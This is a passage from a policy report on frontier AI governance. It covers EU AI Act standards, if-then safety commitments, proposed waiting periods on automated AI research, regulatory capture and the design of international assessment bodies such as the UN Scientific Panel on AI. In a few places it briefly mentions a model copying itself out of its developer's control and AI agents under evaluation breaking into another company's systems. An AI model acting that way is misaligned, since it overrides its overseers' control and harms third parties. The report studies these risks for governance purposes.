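One warning sign would be several developers testing for the same risk in ways that make their results impossible to compare. Regulators could make the duty easier to enforce by publishing a list of practices they consider inadequate, since it is easier to agree on what is below the state of the art than on what the state of the art is.

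### Standards that arrived late

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These systems must be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level, and technical standards are supposed to define what that means in practice. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers.

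In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was about quality management, or how a company organises and documents its work. This standard probably came first because it requires very little agreement on how to measure an AI system.

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed waiting until it had confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. In May 2026 their negotiators agreed to move the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own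 safety laws.

The delay saved companies time they would have spent guessing what the law meant. It also left job applicants without the protection the legislature had voted for, even though the evidence of harm from biased hiring software is much stronger than the evidence for most frontier risks.

Fixed start dates were probably the better choice. If a law takes effect only when its standards are ready, the people who write the standards decide when that happens, and many of them work for the companies the law will regulate. But the standards may not be finished by a fixed date, so the law needs a fallback. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

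### If-then commitments

A government that can't yet justify a safeguard can decide now what evidence would justify it later. AI companies already do something like this. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing risks as their models become more capable. Many of these frameworks contain if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability.

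To write one, a developer usually starts from a way people could be harmed, such as a novice making a biological weapon. It then works out which capability would make this possible and chooses tests that a model with that capability should pass. The warning level has to be lower than the dangerous level, because tests can underestimate a model and the next model may improve a lot before anyone tests it. Finally, the developer names the safeguards and the people who decide whether to apply them.

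How much evidence is needed to trigger a safety commitment depends on how the trigger is worded. A company can promise to act once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, once tests can no longer rule that capability out, or once the company expects a model to have it soon. Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons.

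In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its progress. It based this statement on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

An expectation is a reasonable trigger for this danger. If AI is speeding up AI research, a company that waits for proof will have less time to prepare. However, a forecast depends on its makers' judgement, so outsiders cannot check it against records as they can an observation. Anthropic declared a threshold met based on its forecast, but another company could use an equally uncheckable forecast to declare that its own threshold was still far away. A law that uses expected progress as a trigger should therefore require developers to record their forecasts in advance, so that a regulator can later see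 whose were consistently too low.

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 10 of 200 models have a dangerous capability, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so about two out of three alarms will be false. Nobody knows the real error rates of tests for dangerous capabilities, so a government can't say how often a legal trigger would go off by mistake. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

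Mengesha also finds that the companies' triggers are clear, but that each applies only within one company and to one hazard. None of the policies specifies what to do if, for instance, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself any further. Anthropic's policy also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. That is understandable for a company facing competition, but it lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's commitments.

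Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their if-then plans in advance. Those that failed to act on their plans could lose a bond. The registry would make it easier to spot the most likely failure, in which a company approaches its threshold and then rewrites it. But the bond would work only if someone other than the company decided whether it had reached the threshold.

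### Limits on training and release

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that society may need the option to gain time and that the technical and governance tools for this do not yet exist, but they did not ask for a pause.

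Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, proposed some of these tools on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for a law. Three would extend existing measures by requiring risk assessments, tests, and outside evaluators who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. The other two are a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors, and limits on models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

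Under this plan a government agency could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, calls this close to a licence to train. To use the power fairly, the agency would have to measure how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work, then compare the two. Nobody can do this reliably except in extreme cases. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, still supports the power as better than trusting companies to judge themselves, but expects contested decisions because the science of risk assessment is so weak. If the agency uses the power badly, nobody will be able to predict its decisions from the published test results.

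A waiting period demands less. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, during which a significantly more capable model could not be used to improve the capabilities of future models. The agency would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous. It would still have to know three things:

- Whether the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. A developer could avoid the rule with a series of small improvements, so the agency should compare each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.
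- When the period starts. Developers often keep training a model after they begin using it, so "the end of training" may not be a clear date.
- What staff use the model for. Safety research would be exempt, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. If the recorded share of safety work jumps during every waiting period, some of it is probably mislabelled.

Evaluators inside the company could check the last two from usage logs, which makes a waiting period one of the more enforceable limits.

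The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on its length. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and each model makes the company's research 20% faster than the previous one did. If researchers must wait 14 days to use each new model, they spend 14 of every 60 days on the older one, and their average speed is about 4% lower than with no wait. With a 60-day wait, they are always one model behind, and their speed is about 17% lower. These figures are invented, and they don't account for slower research also delaying the next model.

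Lifland's forecasting model includes that effect. It predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland gives these estimates as the middle of very wide ranges.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to competitive pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. Lifland estimates that 14 days would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also postponed training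 its next model by at least six weeks, but this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the two-or-three-day figure is slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit in the longer run. Amodei prefers limits based on capability because, as Parekh explains, they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could measure computing power much more easily than capability, although it would have to separate research from serving customers, which uses the same chips. Capability is closer to what the public cares about, but enforcing a law based on it today would depend largely on arguments about how capable a model is.

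A full pause has a similar problem. A government could probably tell whether a pause had started in its own country, because large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that it could detect most of them. Deciding when to end the pause is harder, unless it has a fixed length such as six months. A pause until AI is safe can end only when someone can show that AI is safe. Lifland wants to prevent the development of extremely dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely, and expects this to take many years and require an agreement with China. Each country would then also need a way to check that the other was complying.

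### The objection of regulatory capture

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

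The objection has some force, because a company with a large safety staff can meet demanding rules more cheaply than its rivals can, and a rule that judges models by their safeguards favours companies that already have the best safeguards. But Parekh (2026) notes that the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small competitors. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Companies trying to capture a regulator usually ask for a ban on stricter state laws and for protection from liability if they comply.

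A legislature can test for regulatory capture by checking whose behaviour a proposed rule would change. If the rule would require big changes from the sponsor's competitors but none from the sponsor, the sponsor's support is weak evidence that the rule is needed. The 60-to-90-day wait passes this test because Anthropic itself currently waits only 14 days and would have to wait longer.

Sacks would instead rely on the courts to discipline AI companies through product liability, without an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

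Liability suits an immature science in one respect, because courts judge harms after they happen, so nobody has to predict them. But a court must establish that the AI system caused the harm, which may depend on records that only the developer has. Liability also does little to prevent disasters that would cost more than the company is worth. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants regulation in addition to liability. The two complement each other, because the records that a disclosure law creates can later serve as evidence in court. The EU will soon have both, because its revised product liability rules, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026.

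| Measure | What a government has to measure | Possible now? | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether companies publish a framework and follow it | Yes, with access to records | Frameworks become vaguer |
| Incident reporting | How many incidents occur, including unreported ones | Roughly | Outsiders keep finding unreported incidents |
| Audits | Whether companies followed their procedures, and whether the procedures were good enough | Yes for the procedures, mostly no for their quality | Incidents in areas that auditors approved |
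| Compute thresholds | Operations used in training | Yes | Models below the line match those above it |
| State-of-the-art testing | Whether a better test was available | Only for basic practices | Results that nobody can compare |
| Technical standards | Accuracy and robustness, by agreed methods | Mainly for company procedures | Missed deadlines |
| If-then commitments | Whether a model has the stated capability | Yes, but with unknown error rates | Companies rewrite thresholds as they approach them |
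| Waiting periods | Gains in capability, and what staff use a model for | Partly, with evaluators inside the company | A jump in work labelled as safety research |
| Blocking training or release | Whether a model's dangers exceed its safeguards | Only in extreme cases | Decisions that don't follow from test results |
| Liability | Whether an AI system caused a harm | Sometimes, after the fact | Harms too large or too scattered to compensate |

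### Whether the measures work

Very little is known about whether these measures reduce harm. Xavier, drawing on Bengio and colleagues, describes the evidence on their real-world effectiveness as limited. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that current safeguards can't keep up as AI becomes more capable, so a measure that works today may not work for long. Governments can mostly count only activity, such as the 12 companies with new or updated frameworks in 2025. That count doesn't show whether the frameworks changed what any of the companies did.

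The effects of frontier AI laws are particularly hard to measure. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover largely the same few companies, so there is no comparison group. The disasters these laws aim to prevent have not happened, so a year without one doesn't show that the laws work. Some companies had also already promised to do much of what the laws require.

Even simple disclosure rules are hard to evaluate. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20%, and the result became a standard argument for disclosure. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed the data and attributed the fall largely to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions in the region before grading began. They found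 no clear effect of the grades.

The evidence on audits is better. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had someone repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

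A second team could repeat some of the checks that AI auditors can already do, such as confirming that a company ran the tests it claims to have run, even though AI auditors have nothing as simple to measure as smoke from a chimney. Illinois could adopt this arrangement before its audits begin in 2028. It could also pay for a trial round in 2027 to record what companies do before the law applies. Without that record, nobody will be able to tell whether the audits changed anything.

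## Designing an international assessment body

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. An international assessment body lets governments share the work of judging research on these models. It reviews existing research and reports to governments on what is known, disputed and unknown. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Many proposals for an AI body use the IPCC as their starting point.

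### How the climate panel works

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its member governments agree on an outline of the questions each assessment will cover. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses the authors. The authors assess the published literature and write a first draft. Outside experts comment on that draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second.

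At the end, government delegates meet some of the scientists who wrote the full report and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that every amendment must be consistent with the full report. Delegates can therefore change the wording and emphasis but not the findings. A government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily disown the summary later.

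This procedure requires a large independent literature. The physical science volume of the latest assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. With so many papers from so many institutions, a single mistaken study or a funder with a stake in the result rarely changes a conclusion.

Climate assessment also depends on agreed measures. Climate scientists report warming in degrees, and modelling groups around the world run the same simulations using a common protocol, so assessors can compare their results directly. The climate also changes slowly enough that a five-year-old paper still describes the system governments are making decisions about, whereas hardly anyone uses the language models described in papers from five years ago.

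### Proposals to copy it for AI

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They described it as "a central hub that gathers the science" (quoted in Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel*). Like the IPCC, the body would do no research itself.

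Eight days later they and five others published a design for it, the *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The panel would cover only safety and security and have no power to regulate. It would assess what AI can do and estimate when AI might reach particular milestones. It would also protect companies' trade secrets so that they would share detailed information. Two of the seven authors, Suleyman and Dario Amodei, ran AI companies at the time.

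The proposal allows for an immature science in one respect. The panel would rely on commonly agreed metrics and, where none existed, would help to produce them. Producing metrics is a bigger job than gathering existing science, because it takes research to find out whether a new metric works.

Ho and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, had been more doubtful in July 2023. They considered a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC and similar bodies, but saw "a relative lack of existing scientific research on the risks of advanced AI" as an obstacle. They proposed that the commission attract research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. They also suggested that it begin by writing a conceptual framework, as IPBES, the equivalent panel on biodiversity, did, so that researchers from different fields would use the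 same terms.

Political interference is also harder to resist because the field is young. Ho and colleagues point out that if governments nominate the experts, there is no established discipline like climate science to act as a buffer. If a climate expert misstates the literature to please a government, thousands of colleagues can correct the error. Ho and colleagues think the commission is worth attempting in most circumstances, but that one with broad political representation might fail to build a consensus. They suggest that fast technical change might call for less formal advisory panels with less political authority.

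The Carnegie Endowment published a fuller plan, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, in August 2024. Pouget and Dennis (2024), with a large group of co-authors, argue that no single institution can do everything governments want. Building political legitimacy takes years of work with many governments, but the risks of advanced AI are changing too fast, and are too hard to study, for such a slow process. They therefore propose two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years with close government involvement, much as the IPCC does, and independent scientists would produce a narrow one on advanced AI every year. They also warn against a UN report led purely by scientists, because it might lose technical depth without gaining the legitimacy the UN can offer.

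### The two bodies that governments created

An early form of the narrow report already existed. After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead what became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until the report had a permanent international home. Britain's AI Security Institute still provides it, now with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

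The UN took longer to agree on a scientific panel. An advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023 recommended one, and governments agreed in 2024 to create it. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiation over its terms, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls "arduous". The General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

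The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which they present at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. They may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. In a review due in 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel should continue.

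The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US government, which has the most direct power over frontier developers, called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", though two American scientists sit on it. The US is also not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues list as having nominated advisers for the 2026 edition of their report.

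| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Climate change | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military AI |
| Who sets the questions | Governments | The chair and writers, within the summit's mandate | The panel, within the resolution |
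| Who writes | Hundreds of scientists, chosen from nominees | More than 30 writers, led by the chair | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly |
| Evidence | Published research, mostly peer reviewed | Existing research, including preprints and company reports | Existing research, including preprints and company reports |
| Governments' role in the text | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | Their nominees comment on drafts | None |
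| Main reports | Every six to seven years | About once a year | Once a year |
| Disagreement | Fixed scales for confidence and likelihood | The chair decides, and advisers can record dissent | No published procedure as of July 2026 |

The UN panel is close to the arrangement that Pouget and Dennis warned against, since scientists lead it and governments don't approve its reports.

### Scope

A panel that covers only safety can go into technical detail and avoid other political disputes. But many governments care more about whether their citizens will benefit from AI than about frontier risks, and they have little reason to support a body that ignores this. When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its AI panel, China urged the panel to treat help for countries with less AI expertise as a "core issue", and Iran said that developing countries must be heard.

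The UN panel covers seven domains, from AI science and security to agriculture, culture and child safety. That leaves fewer than six members for each domain, while the IPCC had 234 authors for physical science alone. A broad report also has to describe evidence of very uneven strength, from payroll records covering millions of workers to a few laboratory experiments on loss of control. If it presents both with the same confidence, a minister can't tell which finding is better supported.

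A narrow report has the opposite problem of concentrating on the subjects with the least evidence. Bengio and colleagues chose a narrow scope for their 2026 edition, which covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. Their choice is reasonable as long as readers don't conclude that the omitted harms are less serious. Some of those harms, such as bias, are better documented than the risks the report covers.

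The UN panel is not allowed to cover military AI, a limit that negotiators tightened in stages. *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025), a draft from June 2025, used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement on digital cooperation. The draft of 24 June applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the draft of 17 July extended it to everything the panel does. The final text kept the July wording.

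The exclusion probably made agreement easier, since states rarely want outsiders to examine their armed forces. Much of the evidence is also classified, so a panel that reviews published research would have had little to assess. But the same general-purpose AI model can have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank, a criminal gang or an army, and the panel can assess only the first two uses. Under a strict reading of the resolution, it can't even list military use as a gap in the evidence. Governments should therefore not assume that military uses are safe because the panel doesn't mention them.

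### Reviewing research or producing it

The UN resolution asks for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", as the IPCC does. Leaving testing to a separate body has a clear advantage, since assessors who run their own tests have a stake in defending them when they review the field. Testing also requires computing power, specialist staff and access to unreleased models. Ho and colleagues gave this work to a separate institution, an AI Safety Project, but still worried that it might not get enough access to models and might draw safety researchers away from the leading laboratories.

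The argument for having the panel run its own tests is that a review can't report what nobody has studied. This matters less for climate change because governments have paid for decades of observations. But there may be no independent research on the newest AI models when the panel writes about them, and a panel that only reviewed existing work would then have to describe older models or repeat what the developer has published.

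The IPCC gets new evidence without doing its own research, and an AI panel could do the same. A separate research programme sets the common protocol for climate simulations and times its work so that IPCC authors can use the results. Government testing institutes could likewise run an agreed set of tests on the same AI models every year and publish the results before the panel starts writing. The NAAIMES guidance is a start, though it would have to cover more than automated tests.

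A review body can also shape what other people study. For each important question it can't answer, it could describe the missing study and say which results would change its assessment. Governments could fund the most useful of these studies, and the body could list in its next report which ones had been done. This would go further than a general call for more research, and would show after a few years whether the gaps were closing.

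### Preprints and company data

The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed work but lets authors use other sources if they check the quality. In 2007 it wrongly reported that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article, and the IPCC's authors had not checked the report properly. The IPCC apologised in 2010 and later tightened its procedures.

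An AI panel that accepted only peer-reviewed papers would avoid some errors of this kind, but it would also miss most of what is known about current models, which appears in preprints and company reports. It would be better to check findings in proportion to their importance. If a headline conclusion depends on a preprint, someone on the panel should examine the data and ask an outside expert to review it. A preprint that is one of 30 sources for a minor point needs much less attention.

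Relying on unpublished company data would make an international panel's findings harder to check. Suleyman and colleagues wanted companies to be comfortable sharing information "at a high level of detail", which requires confidentiality. Readers who doubt a sentence in an IPCC report can look up the papers it cites, but readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic had to trust METR's judgement. The panel would face this problem with many companies at once. Developers might also share even less with it than with METR, because some of its members would be citizens of rival states.

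The panel could still use confidential evidence if it reported the resulting findings separately. For example, if public studies support low confidence in a finding and confidential data raise this to medium, the panel could publish both ratings. Readers would then see how much they were taking on trust, and a company couldn't influence the main conclusion with data that nobody else can examine.

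Companies can also contribute by commenting on drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the firms that reviewed the 2026 edition of the safety report. Companies know their own systems and can correct mistakes about them, but they have more reason to correct mistakes that make them look bad than ones that make them look good. The IPCC publishes its review comments and the authors' replies. If an AI panel did the same, outsiders could check which changes companies had asked for and which they got.

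### Choosing experts and managing their interests

Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied to join the UN Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them all. Under the resolution, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

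Broad membership makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem that rich countries overlook, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may also make the scientific difficulties harder to overcome. This trade-off is mild in an established field such as climate science, where most countries have competent researchers. Few people, however, have worked on training or testing a frontier AI model, and many of them work for the developers. Ho and colleagues also want a commission to recruit people "at the cutting edge of technological development", which would make it hard to keep the commission independent of industry.

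Governments disagreed about much of the panel's design, but they widely agreed that it should be independent of large technology companies. Even so, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms, as Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The limit on nationality did not exclude any of the four, because both American members are university professors. The limit on affiliation allows two members from each company but does not cap the total from industry.

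Four members can't outvote the other 36, but they could have a lot of influence if the panel divides its work by subject, because one of them may be the only person in a small group who knows how developers train frontier models. The safety report gets similar expertise by letting companies comment while its own writers decide what to publish. That seems better, though it doesn't remove industry's influence, since many academics also receive money from these companies.

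A panel has to manage the conflicts of interest it can't avoid. The resolution requires members to disclose theirs when nominated and afterwards, but it doesn't say that anyone will publish the disclosures. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three existing systems. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

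Tucker and colleagues recommend the European system for the UN panel, together with a standing committee and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. They found no declarations by individual members in July 2026, but noted that this is not evidence of capture. (Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel.) In September, Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses. Readers could check such an allegation if declarations were published.

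The General Assembly gave the panel no new budget and encouraged voluntary contributions, which are supposed to be public. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel has not published the amounts or any conditions attached, and they suggest pooling the money so that no donor pays for a particular report.

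Members can also have ties to governments. Ukraine abstained in the appointment vote because it was concerned that an expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest.

The two AI bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the safety report. This overlap helps coordinate the two bodies, as Pouget and Dennis recommended, but it makes agreement between them weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

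### How much influence governments should have

Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a trade-off between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Scientists need to be free to report findings that governments dislike, but governments are more likely to use a report if they helped choose its questions and it takes account of conditions in their countries.

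In the negotiations over the panel, developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide it on administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. According to Oweke, the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both positions are understandable. Researchers from rich countries may set the agenda if there is no such channel, and a government could use one to put pressure on the scientists.

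The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (May 2025) offered a compromise. Scientists would write the report, and a council of governments could amend it, with each change requiring a two-thirds majority. The council would try to approve the final text by consensus, with a two-thirds vote if that failed, and dissenting members could add footnotes. A single country could not block the report, as it can under the IPCC's rule.

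The voting numbers help explain why such a compromise is difficult. If all 193 UN members had a seat on the council, the 134 developing countries would hold 69% of the votes, just over two-thirds. Voting together, they could amend or approve a report without any rich country's support. A smaller council with seats divided by region could avoid this, but governments would then argue about how to divide them.

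Government approval is also riskier when the science is immature. The requirement that amendments fit the evidence restrains governments much less when the evidence supports many different statements. An IPCC delegate can't change a best estimate of 1.07°C of human-caused warming to 0.5°C, because the full report contradicts the lower figure. On loss of control, however, the same few experiments could support either "there is no strong evidence that this will happen" or "current evidence cannot rule this out", which are both accurate but suggest opposite policies.

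For that reason, keeping governments from changing the text is probably right for now. They could still suggest questions at the start and publish their own replies at the end, which would give them a say without letting them rewrite findings. In the final arrangement, the panel alone decides what it publishes, and its findings don't need approval from governments or the UN.

But governments also left the panel without rules of procedure. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of all member states that sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, preparing reports and making decisions. Oweke says that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as apply them. This lets the panel adapt quickly, but it also means they write the rules that should constrain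 their own conduct. Publishing the rules before the next report would at least let outsiders check whether the panel had followed them.

The arrangements for the secretariat are similarly vague. Oweke reports that member states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it, because UN agencies compete for money and for control of AI policy. The panel's FAQ nevertheless lists that office as the coordinator, with staff from two other UN agencies, and states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues want the secretariat to be formally separate from the scientific work.

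### How often to report

The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment and IPBES about three, which allows time for several rounds of review. A cycle that long would be too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, task length grows between threefold and eightfold in one year, and more than a thousandfold in six. The trend may not continue, but a report written on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems long out of use.

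Annual reports leave much less time for checking. The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, less than four months later. It called the report preliminary and promised a first comprehensive one in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The safety report has a somewhat longer schedule. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and the report came out in February 2026.

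Thematic briefs exist because even a year can be too long to wait for an assessment. The UN panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, about a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" in time for a meeting of world leaders (UN Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Readers can easily miss this difference because both carry the panel's name.

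Fast reporting is more necessary in an immature field, but also more error-prone. A single striking experiment can dominate a small literature for months before anyone tries to replicate it, and a panel that reports every few months will sometimes have to reverse itself. The panel could reduce the damage by updating different kinds of finding on different schedules. Test scores need updating several times a year, while a judgement about how well benchmarks predict real behaviour can wait for a full review. The panel should also state the date of the evidence for each finding and the models it covers, so that legislators don't quote the finding two years later as if it described current systems.

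### Stating confidence and dissent

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. Together, the two ratings determine a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If the authors can also estimate a probability, they express it in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

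Reporting the amount of evidence separately from the level of agreement would help with AI, because "we don't know" can have two causes. If a risk has hardly been studied, a government should pay for studies. But if many studies already conflict, another like them may add little, and it would be better to find out why the results differ. For example, a developer and outside critics may have used different set-ups.

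The probability words are harder to apply, because calling a risk with no past cases "unlikely" would make a personal judgement look like a measurement. The 2026 safety report does include forecasts, using new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. These are useful if readers can see who made them and how much they differed, which an average alone would hide.

An assessment body also needs a way to decide what to publish when its experts disagree. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the chair and secretariat seek consensus among the advisers whom governments nominate. If there is no consensus, the chair decides, and advisers who still disagree can have their views noted. This is quick and prevents one adviser from holding up the report. But it gives the chair a lot of power over contested findings,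 and many of the important findings in a young field are contested.

The UN panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus. Its first report instead states that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the panel explain what counts as consensus, present competing views with the reasons for each, and use fixed terms for uncertainty.

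Members could also rate the main findings privately before and after discussing them. Discussion can clear up misreadings, as it did in Baig and colleagues' study, but it can also lead people to defer to a famous colleague. Publishing both sets of ratings, without names, would show how much members had changed their views and how divided they still were. Currently, a "broad consensus" of 40 people could mean that one member disagreed with a finding or that 15 did.

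## Judging the assessments produced so far

The *International AI Safety Report* has had two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them. The UN panel has followed its Preliminary Report of July 2026 with two thematic briefs. These publications are enough to judge whether the claims in them are accurate, whether readers can tell how uncertain the claims are, how quickly they go out of date, and whether anyone uses them. Few ministers read either report in full, so the claims also have to stay accurate when press offices and news agencies summarize them.

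### A claim about task length

In 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The researchers fitted a curve to this decline for each model to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

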